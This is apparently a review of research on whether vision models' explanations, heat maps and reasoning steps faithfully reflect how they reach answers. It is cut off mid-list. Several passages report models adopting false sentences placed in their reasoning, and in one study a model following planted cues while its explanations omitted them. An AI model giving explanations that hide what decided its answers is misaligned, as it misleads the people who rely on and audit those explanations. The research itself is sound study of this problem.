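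Some newer models also take visual steps while they reason. They call a tool that enlarges part of the image, and the enlarged crop becomes part of the input for the next step. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, intervened on these steps. Let A be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let V be the crops and T the text of the reasoning. The visual effect is

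VE = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T],

which is the accuracy after replacing the crops minus the accuracy with the original crops. The replacements came from elsewhere in the same image. For the textual effect, the group kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. GPT-4o also judged how often the original crops supported the model's answer and how often they were enough to answer the question correctly. The table gives results for questions about small objects in large photographs, with effects in percentage points and the last two columns in percent.

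| Model | Crops replaced | Text corrupted | Crops support the answer | Crops are sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 | 26.2 | 41.0 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −3.7 | −17.8 | 61.3 | 75.9 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, replacing the crops made no statistically significant difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their visual steps. They attribute this to training that rewarded the models for using the zoom tool regardless of what the crop contained.

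The comparison favours text, however, because a corrupted sentence can assert something false, while a misplaced crop usually just lacks the object. The models also still had the complete photograph and any text that already described the original crop. The small visual effect therefore shows that the crops added little to these other sources, but the models may still have used the photograph.

To improve the crops, Liu and colleagues trained their own model with a reward for crops that are sufficient to answer the question and as small as possible. The crops became much more relevant, and replacing them now had a significant effect. But corrupting the text also did more harm. The visual effect is about a fifth of the textual effect for both Pixel-Reasoner and the new model, so the training seems to have made both the crops and the text more influential without changing their relative influence.

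*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the opposite for models that generate their own intermediate images. Removing or distorting such an image did more harm than removing or contradicting the intermediate text. One likely reason is that a generated image can hold intermediate results that exist nowhere else, whereas a crop only enlarges part of a photograph the model already has.

### A false sentence in the reasoning

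In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (November 2026) tested how models answer when their reasoning contradicts an image that stays available. They inserted one sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, Kimi-VL correctly answered that a cap was black, but answered "red" about the same photograph when its reasoning began with the statement that the cap was red.

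The study used 3,000 questions and ten models with openly available parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. To exclude questions that were too hard, the group counted only those that a model answered correctly both unaided and after being given a true sentence. In the last row of the table, a written description, a data table or the original text of a mathematics problem replaced the image. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

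| Inserted sentence and evidence | Everyday scenes | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence, image | 94 | 96 | 94 |
| False sentence, image | 50 | 69 | 78 |
| False sentence, text | 86 | 79 | 87 |

When given a false sentence about an everyday scene, Gemma 4 gave the right answer 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16%. Accuracy averaged 47.5% even on questions that a model had answered unaided with more than 99% confidence, so uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the errors.

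In these results, changing one sentence of the written reasoning often changes the answer, so the text is part of the process that produces the answer. But a sentence can influence the answer without reporting anything the model detected in the image. In the cap example, the sentence "the cap is red" contributed to the answer "red" even though it was false.

A model's final answer can also differ from the one its reasoning reached. In 742 of 2,914 cases where the reasoning had settled on the false answer, the final answer was correct. In a sample that Lyu and colleagues examined more closely, more than half of these recoveries used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence. A reader of such an explanation would see a false premise and a correct answer, with no stated link between them.

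The group tested whether the false sentence reduced the models' attention to the image. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each item in a transformer draws on the others. Attention to the image was usually similar whether or not a model adopted the false claim. Even when MiMo-VL gave the false answer, its attention was 3.9 times as dense inside the object in question as in the rest of the image. On a heat map of this attention, the model would have appeared to be checking the object.

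The sentence's position also mattered. When the group moved it from the reasoning to the user's message, Kimi-VL's accuracy on everyday scenes rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma 4's fell from 84% to 37%. Describing a model as relying more on text than on the image would hide this difference.

Lyu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Increasing the models' attention to the image changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.
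- Adding a sentence that announced a check against the image helped all ten models on everyday scenes, by 2 to 15 points. It also made some models abandon true statements, especially on charts and mathematics.
- Training on examples that correct a false statement worked best. Recovery rose from 61% to 88% for InternVL3.5 and from 70% to 85% for MiMo-VL.

The training also helped when the false statement began with "Looking at the image", a wording that was not in the examples. Similar training on true statements raised InternVL3.5's recovery to only 70% and lowered MiMo-VL's to 59%, so most of the improvement came from the examples of correction.

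### Checking the steps one by one

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning steps that a model generates on its own. A second vision-language model separates the steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, then compares each description with the image. The paper calls a description faithful if it is true of the image. This report would call such a description accurate, since it could still be unfaithful to the computation behind the answer.

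Claude 4 Sonnet was the best checker, but its agreement with people was 0.93 out of 1 on which steps describe the image and only 0.69 on whether those descriptions are accurate. Its judgements are therefore more useful for comparing models than for verifying a single explanation.

One way to reduce inaccurate descriptions is to have a checker find the first one, then have the model generate that step again with an instruction to follow the image. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, this reduced the share of inaccurate descriptions by the model ThinkLite-VL from 8.4% to 1.7% on MMVP, a benchmark of visual perception, and raised its share of right answers from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, inaccurate descriptions fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but right answers fell to 32.0%, so more accurate descriptions don't guarantee better answers. The corrected text also reflects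 what the checker found in the image, which makes it weaker evidence of what ThinkLite-VL detected.

### Naming one cue and omitting another

An explanation can contain only accurate statements and still omit the cue that decided the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions by adding misleading suggestions. The model had to name the colour of one of several coloured polygons in an image. Marks in the image, a written hint, or both pointed to one wrong option. The true colour was always visible.

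The group tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 images that it had handled correctly without suggestions. With the marks alone, the model chose the endorsed wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of these explanations mentioned no suggestion. With both the marks and the hint, it chose the wrong answer 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither. The explanations disclosed a suggestion much more often when the hint was added, even though the model was wrong almost every time.

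Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 named only the hint. Those explanations are incomplete at best, since the marks alone had produced 44 errors. The test can't show whether the hint or the marks decided a particular answer when either might have been enough.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also asked the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any suggestions. On 40 matched images, unacknowledged errors fell from six to none, but total errors stayed at 39. The newer Qwen3.5-9B was harder to mislead. It followed the marks in 8 of 48 cases, and the marks and hint together in 24, with an acknowledgement every time.

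### How answers and explanations use the image

*Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2025) compares an answer with its explanation without adding false information. It uses Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind the SHAP heat maps. Suppose that a model gives the word "yellow" a probability of 0.1 with neither the question nor the image, 0.5 with the question alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.8 with both. The question adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the image, for an average of 0.5. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the question, for an average of 0.2. The two averages total 0.7, so the text's share is 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

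The real calculation does this for each piece of text and each image patch, then adds up the sizes of their contributions. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to four models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each. On a standard set of questions about photographs, text made up 85% to 97% of the total contribution to the answers. Across all the tests, text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations, so the explanations drew more on the image than the answers did.

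A model can have a large text share and still need the image to answer. If "yellow" had a probability of 0.8 with both inputs and zero otherwise, the text and the image would each get half the credit, although the colour came entirely from the image. A description of a street also naturally uses more of the picture than the single word "yellow" does.

Parcalabescu and Frank therefore also measured how similarly the parts of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the three older models generally scored below zero, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, scored above zero. A faithful explanation should have a positive score, but a positive score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because two different computations can draw on the same parts of an image.

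Asking for an explanation can change a model's answer. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, gave four models a few labelled photographs and asked them to classify a new one. The models first returned only the category, then repeated the task with increasingly formal explanations, from ordinary sentences to logical statements. Accuracy fell at each step, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most formal one. Each condition had 416 trials, so at least 15 answers changed from right to wrong.

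Better explanations tended to accompany right answers, particularly when they named features that distinguish the category. But one would expect this even if the explanations had no influence on the answers, because it is hard to give accurate reasons for a wrong answer.

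## Why one description can fit several mechanisms, and how to tell them apart

A strategy label can match every answer a model has given and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose only 110 photographs of cows and camels exist, and a researcher has recorded a classifier's answers to 100 of them. There are 2¹⁰ ways to label the other ten "cow" or "camel", so 1,024 different rules for labeling all 110 photographs match her records. Most of these rules are absurd, but "classify by the animal" and "classify by the background" may both be among them.

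Testing the last ten photographs would leave one rule, but several mechanisms could still implement it. For example, a task might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a correct output of 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A researcher can test all four possible cases. One network might detect whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another might separately detect the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is. Both networks would be right in all four cases, so no further test of their answers could distinguish them.

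Real image classifiers of similar size and accuracy can also differ in how they combine evidence. Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided photographs into 49 squares and blurred most of the squares. They searched for the smallest sets of sharp squares that gave a network at least 90% of its original confidence. They then removed squares from these sets and counted the combinations that still gave at least half the original confidence. The convolutional network VGG19 had about 330 such combinations per photograph, compared with about 7,270 for the vision transformer Swin-T.

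Swin-T's confidence therefore tends to fall gradually as parts of the object disappear. VGG19 more often needs a small combination of parts to be complete, but any of several combinations is enough. The averages may exaggerate the typical difference, because each extra square in a set doubles the number of possible combinations, so a few large sets could dominate. The description "it recognises the harvester by its parts" would fit both networks, even though Swin-T mostly adds up evidence and VGG19 works more like a list of alternatives.

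### Six networks and one set of ratings

Networks that predict people's judgements raise the same problem, because a good prediction doesn't reveal what it was based on. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied ratings that 25 people had given to AI-generated images, one for how real each image looked and one for its quality. They kept 1,367 images after excluding those that were never meant to look real, such as illustrations.

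They took six existing image networks, kept their parameters fixed, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average authenticity rating. They trained each predictor ten times, with different random starting values and different splits of the images into training and test sets. The correlations between the predictions and people's ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Because the raters disagreed, even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.82.

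The ten versions of each architecture produced similar Grad-CAM heat maps, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Agreement between architectures was much weaker, with low to moderate correlations for Grad-CAM and near-zero correlations for a method that covers small squares of the image and records how the predicted rating changes. The one clear exception for the second method was VGG16 and VGG19, two variants of the same design, whose maps correlated at 0.35.

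The contrast arises partly because all ten versions of a predictor shared the same fixed image network, which limited how much their maps could differ. Heat maps also depend heavily on the method that produces them. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) found that maps for one network varied far more between methods than between independently trained copies of the network. Two predictors could therefore use similar information and still get different maps, for instance if the method suits one design better than the other.

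The ratings themselves give better evidence that the networks differ. Authenticity and quality ratings correlate at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by estimating quality alone. To test for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well a prediction P matches authenticity A once both have been adjusted for quality Q:

r(A, P | Q) = (r_AP − r_AQ r_QP) / √((1 − r_AQ²)(1 − r_QP²)).

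For the network EfficientNetB3, r_AP is 0.50 and r_QP is 0.47, which gives about 0.22. The researchers calculated the value separately for each of the ten versions and got an average of 0.20.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Authenticity, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
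| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

VGG16 predicted authenticity slightly better than EfficientNetB3, but only because authentic-looking images also tend to have high quality. The description "it judges how real the image looks" would fit both networks' scores but would be misleading about VGG16. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions raised the correlation with people's judgments to 0.73, well above that of any single architecture. Averaging helps most when predictors make different mistakes, so this also suggests that the networks use partly different information.

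Jiang and colleagues compared networks more directly with a cross-test. They showed a second network only the region that the first network's heat map marked as important, and recorded the second network's confidence. Convolutional networks and transformers formed separate groups in this test. Unlike a correlation between two heat maps, the test measures whether the marked region affects an output.

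Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to learn about people as well as networks, which takes more than a faithful explanation of a network. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accuracy measures how well a model's outputs match the world's, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does. Even a perfectly faithful map of the Barlow Twins predictor would therefore only suggest what people look at, and researchers would still have to test that on people.

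### Fingerprints of right and wrong answers

Researchers can summarise a strategy as a list of numbers instead of a phrase. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* for Physion, a collection of simulated physical scenes. A person or model watches about 1.5 seconds of video, then predicts whether two marked objects will touch. They tested three vision transformers of equal size on 1,200 videos, each of which about 100 people had also judged.

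The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. But its majority answer over eight training runs differed from people's majority answer on 26.4% of the videos, while the majority answers of two random halves of the people differed on only 4.8%. Two solvers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 39%, so the videos that were difficult for the model were only partly the same as those that were difficult for people.

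To describe the pattern, the group recorded 37 properties of each scene, such as the number of distracting objects, their speeds and the number of collisions. Let yᵢ be 1 if a model's majority answer on video i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let xᵢ be the list of properties. Ridge regression finds the weights β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β · xᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights small. The researchers call these weights a strategy fingerprint and compare two of them by their cosine, which is 1 when the weights have the same proportions. With only two properties, the fingerprints (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8, and (2, 1) and (1, −2) have a cosine of 0.

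The three models' fingerprints had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.75 with one another and 0.27 to 0.34 with people's. The similarities to people were not statistically significant, so there may be a weak similarity or none. Whether the target was still moving when the video stopped had one of the largest weights for the models. People's accuracy depended more on the number of distracting objects and the scene's total kinetic energy.

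Li and colleagues caution that the fingerprints are correlations, not causal mechanisms, and that they use "strategy" as shorthand for a statistical pattern. For example, seven of the 37 properties describe what happens after the video stops, such as when the objects first touch. Neither the models nor the people could see these events, so a large weight on one of them can only show that it is correlated with how easy or difficult the videos are.

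A visible property may have a weight in the fingerprint even if the model doesn't use that property. For example, if scenes with many objects more often hide the target, a model that is insensitive to the number of objects will still make more mistakes in crowded scenes. The fingerprint is therefore a detailed description of behaviour, which can help predict where a model will fail. Physion's scenes come from a physics simulator, so a researcher could test whether a model relies on the number of objects by adding distracting objects that leave the target in view and the outcome unchanged.

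### Switching a feature off and swapping its value

Such edits show what a model responds to, but testing a claim about its mechanism also requires changes inside the network. Once researchers have found an internal feature and given it a provisional name, they can run an image through the network, set the feature's activity to zero where it arises, and let the later layers process the result. The feature's effect is the resulting change in the output, for instance in the "cow" score.

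Alternatively, they can give the feature the value it has for a different image. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this method, called activation patching, as three runs:

1. Run a source image through the network and store the feature's activity.
2. Run a target image and record the output.
3. Run the target image again, but replace the feature's activity with the stored value before the later layers use it.

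If f is the output and z the feature's activity,

effect = f(target, with z from source) − f(target).

In an invented example, the two grass networks both contain three internal features. T is 1 when the image contains the texture of grass, G is 1 when the ground is green, and B is 1 for every image. The first network, which detects the texture of grass blades, computes its "cow" score as 3T + B. The second, which measures the amount of green, computes it as 3G + B. Both give a cow on grass a score of 4 and the same cow on sand a score of 1. The researcher uses the grass picture as the target and the sand picture as the source.

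| Change while the network processes the grass picture | "Cow" score, network 1 | "Cow" score, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| T takes its value from the sand picture | 1 | 4 |
| G takes its value from the sand picture | 4 | 1 |
| B takes its value from the sand picture | 4 | 4 |
| B switched off | 3 | 3 |

Swapping T has an effect of −3 in the first network and none in the second. Both networks have a feature that could accurately be called "grass texture", so finding one would not have distinguished them. A photograph of a green carpet would have, but the researcher would have had to think of it, whereas the swap needs only the two pictures she already has.

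The last two rows show that switching a feature off and swapping its value can give different results. B contributes to the score but carries no information about the picture. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. But giving the selected units the values they had for other capital cities changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. This suggests that the units don't hold the knowledge about the city in question.

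### Counting shapes with a vision transformer

Swaps can also show when a network uses the information inside it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. In one pair of images, the first showed a square and a rectangle, and the second was the same picture without the rectangle. The network's answers were 2 and 1.

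The researchers copied the activity for the rectangle's patches from the first run into the second. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only when they did it in an early layer. Copying the activity for the square in the middle layers also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square looks identical in both pictures. By those layers, the activity at the square's position evidently depends on what else is in the picture.

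Huang and Chang swapped the activity of a vision transformer's classification token, the extra token that supplies its category scores, and found that this changed the answer only in the last layers. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the count from the activity at different points. The probe could read the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, long before swapping that token's activity had any effect. In the final layers, it could also read the count from the patches that contained shapes, although swapping those patches no longer changed the answer.

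A successful probe is weak evidence for a mechanism, because it finds information that the network may not use at that point. The researchers' preliminary explanation is that in the middle layers the extra item is still receiving new information from the patches, so a swapped value doesn't last. In pictures with more shapes, swapping the activity at a single shape moved the answer towards the source count, but often not all the way. For example, with three shapes in the source picture and one in the target, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The swaps locate information that influences the count but don't show how the network adds up the shapes.

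### From a Granny Smith to a freight car

Testing one feature at a time doesn't show how features connect, and those connections are part of the mechanism. Researchers call a part of a network that carries out a task a circuit. Kim, Kim and colleagues traced circuits through all layers of vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). They first trained sparse autoencoders on the activity after each layer and named 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

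Their replacement model is a simplified network made of these features. It leaves out the attention steps, through which patches exchange information, and averages each feature over all patches. To build a circuit, the group starts with the few features in the last layer that contribute most to the category score. It then selects the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and continues back to the first layer. The importance of a connection from feature u to a later feature d is approximately

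I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀),

where m is the category's score relative to the average category and u₀ is the feature's median activity. If raising d by 1 raises the score by 2, raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and u is 3 above its median, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This is a quick estimate of what an actual intervention on u would do through d, and it can be wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the change.

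For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most important features in the early layers respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature in layer 9 is active only for Granny Smiths. For a photograph of a freight car, three features feed the final "freight car" feature. They respond to wheels, containers and graffiti, which often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet.

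Graffiti is a shortcut for recognising freight cars, so the group switched off the graffiti feature. They did the same in six other categories where earlier work had reported misleading cues, each time finding the feature from the circuit for a single image. They then measured how well the category scores separated real examples from images that contained only the misleading cue, such as graffiti without a freight car. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a category reached 0.917.

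This intervention is good evidence that the network relied on these features, and it produced a useful repair. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit, because the repair would have worked even if some of the arrows in the diagram were wrong. The result also doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm, since other researchers had already identified the misleading cues.

The group tested the circuits separately on 1,500 images. For the transformer trained with category labels, circuits of various sizes reproduced 94.1% of the category score on average, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Switching off a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its features in later layers by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. The circuits therefore account for the score much better than for the steps leading to it.

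### Training a cue away

An older way to remove a shortcut is to continue training on images that don't contain the cue. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied why this can fail in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. To pictures from ten categories, they added a small box whose position indicated the category. In one experiment, 60% of the training pictures had the box. They then continued training on 2,500 pictures without boxes, using either the ordinary method or a new one. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

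| Further training | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Usual box, picture from another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| New method | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

In the last column, an answer counts as right if it matches the box. After ordinary training, the network did well without the box but followed it whenever it was there. Anyone who tested the two networks only on pictures without boxes would have found them almost equally good.

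The new method came from a question about the networks' parameters. One can think of a network as a point θ in a space with one dimension for each parameter, and the straight path between two networks as

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1.

Every point on this path is also a network, and the group measured how well these intermediate networks performed. Between a network that relied on the box and one trained without it, performance collapsed along the straight path, even after the researchers reordered the units to match as well as possible, but they found a curved path along which performance stayed good. They conjectured that two networks must use different mechanisms if performance does not stay good along the straight path between them. Ordinary further training often produced a network that still used the shortcut, and performance stayed good along the straight path back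 to the old network. The new method therefore trains the network so that performance is bad along that path, and also trains it to represent pictures with and without the box similarly.

Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean something closer to what other researchers call reliance. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the image leave both networks' performance unaffected. Two networks that ignore the box but recognise aeroplanes by different internal steps would count as similar. The conjecture thus connects a network's parameters to the cues it uses, but doesn't identify the computation.

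### Backups, disruptive values and rival circuits

A feature can matter even if switching it off changes nothing. Suppose a third grass network gives a "cow" score of 4 if it detects either green or the texture of grass. If an image has both, switching off either feature alone leaves the score at 4, while switching off both lowers it to 0. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output after a swap as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but in this network it would also be in the part that was swapped. Yavuz describes two cases from language models. Wang and colleagues found attention heads (components that move information between items) that took over when researchers disabled the main ones. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for disabled earlier ones, which they called the Hydra effect.

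Results from vision-language models are a similar reason for caution. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that swapping single attention heads in the image encoder did little to restore the right answer to questions about directions, while swapping the encoder's entire output restored 98% to 100% of the effect. The information seems to be spread over many components, so a search through them one by one could have missed it.

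*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) swapped models' activity between runs on a blue banana and a yellow one. In most of the models for which the paper reports separate figures, swapping only the activity for the image had nearly the same effect as swapping everything, but in Qwen2-VL it had 70% of the full effect. Swapping only the activity for the text changed at most 2% of answers in any model. In Qwen2-VL, the two partial effects add up to much less than the full effect, so some of the influence appears only when both parts are swapped together.

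Unnatural values cause the opposite problem by making an effect seem more specific than it is. A feature may never be zero in normal use, and the later layers may respond to a zero in ways that are poor evidence of how they usually work. Values from another image are individually more natural, but they can still be inconsistent with the rest of the activity.

Yavuz measured this with two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where a model must first identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. When he gave 12 units the values they had for the simpler question whose answer is "Simba", three small language models began their answer with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Random units never had this effect. But values from an unrelated question also reduced the right answer's lead over the intermediate one, typically by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect was disruption that needed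 no information about Simba. A swap between a grass picture and a sand picture needs the same control, for instance separate swaps with pictures of a different pasture and a kitchen.

The same experiment showed that more than one group of units can be sufficient to change the model's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases in which the 12 units changed the preferred answer, two smaller sets with no units in common could each change it alone. Saying that "these 12 units" produce the answer would wrongly suggest that all of them are needed.

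In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found far more alternatives in a network small enough to search completely. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three units each, to detect when exactly one of two inputs was 1. They then removed units and connections in every possible way and found 85 reduced networks that still gave only right answers. The activity in each of these was consistent with an average of 536 different sets of logical steps, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of which contradict one another. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and shrank when a network had to learn several tasks at once.

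Some of these explanations would fail a stricter test, since a reduced network that can do the task alone isn't necessarily what the full network uses. But interventions didn't single out one explanation either. The group took two candidate algorithms and matched their steps to parts of the full network. They then changed a step in the algorithm and the matching activity in the network, and checked whether the outputs changed in the same way. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different matches. The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody knows whether large vision models have as many rival explanations, because nobody can search them completely.

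### How much detail is enough

An explanation can be right about the main steps and leave out how each one works. The Granny Smith circuit goes from green to round to a specific apple, but the replacement model skips the attention steps that combine information from different patches. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain what happens in the attention modules or in the feed-forward modules, which process each patch separately. The circuit also doesn't specify how the network combines colour and shape. A very green pear might get a high score if the network adds them up, but would not if it requires both.

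Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to such gaps, which is that an explanation only needs to support prediction or control. On this view, two contradictory circuits can both be acceptable explanations if each serves the purpose at hand. Whether the reply succeeds depends on that purpose.

A behavioural description is enough to predict errors on images similar to those already tested. Someone who knows that V-JEPA2 is 10.5 percentage points behind people on dominoes and 11.8 points ahead on scenes with linked objects can decide where to trust it without knowing what it computes. Choosing new training images requires knowing what the model relies on. If the "cow" score depends on grass, it makes sense to add photographs of cows on beaches and of empty pastures, whether the network detects the colour green or blades of grass. Removing a shortcut by switching off a feature also requires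 knowing which feature carries it, but not how the network computes that feature. The graffiti repair worked at this level of detail.

Coarse descriptions are much less useful for images unlike any that researchers have tried. "It goes by the grass" doesn't predict the answer for a cow on a green carpet, because the two grass networks give different answers. Coarse descriptions also can't show that a repair is complete. Another route may still carry the information after one graffiti feature is switched off, and the third grass network would keep its "cow" score after the same kind of repair. To rule this out, researchers would have to switch off features together, use values that the network encounters, and test the repaired network on images not used to find the feature.

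## How strategy labels affect people's judgement of a system

Studies of how people judge a system from strategy labels measure three different things: whether readers feel they understand the model, whether they can predict its output, and whether they catch its errors. A reader can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose someone believes that the invented background classifier relies on the animal. She expects it to name the animal correctly in every photograph, and she is right about 95 of the 100. She has good reason to feel she understands the classifier, but she will miss all five of its errors.

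### Confidence without accuracy

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which the solver picks one of eight pictures to complete a pattern. The students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

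| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (%) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation slightly raised their confidence, but it didn't improve their accuracy or help them catch errors. On puzzles where a student had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

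Some of these written explanations were also poor evidence of what the AI had detected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote them, sometimes miscounted the shapes, so the researchers added the correct counts to the prompt for some puzzles. Its explanations for those puzzles could cite counts that it had not obtained from the image.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a similar pattern among ten clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had matched to the new one. The last improvement was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose slightly at both steps.

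Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

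A stricter test of understanding is to ask people to predict a model's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with 1,150 people. Participants studied example images with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new images without heat maps. As a control, one group studied maps that marked the conspicuous parts of each image independently of the classifier.

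The first of the three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used one that sorted leaves, which is hard for people without training. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions, for two of the six heat-map methods.

| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
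|---|---|---|---|
| No heat maps | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Maps of conspicuous parts | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Heat maps helped people greatly with the huskies and wolves. If the bright area lies around the animal, the location of that area is enough to suggest the label "it goes by the background", which covers nearly every image. With ImageNet, none of the six heat-map methods helped more than having no heat map. Colin and colleagues found that the usual measures of faithfulness didn't predict which maps would be useful. A better predictor was how hard it was to tell *what* in the highlighted area mattered to the classifier.

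*HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people, including heat maps and comparisons with parts of training images. The explanations increased people's trust even in wrong predictions, and didn't enable them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which differ greatly from person to person. It adds that participants didn't see how strongly the model had matched each part, although such models use these values to classify an image. These objections apply mainly to the methods that compare parts of images, and don't explain the poor results for heat maps in Colin and colleagues' ImageNet task, which asked only for predictions.

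### Shortcuts that people don't notice

An auditor usually wants to know whether a model has a fault that nobody has described yet. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal such faults, using planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to images from other categories made the model choose the cue's category more than 85% of the time.

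They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw either the classifier's predictions alone or predictions with one of three aids:

- heat maps
- the training images that had most influenced the classifier
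- scores for how much certain named concepts affected the output

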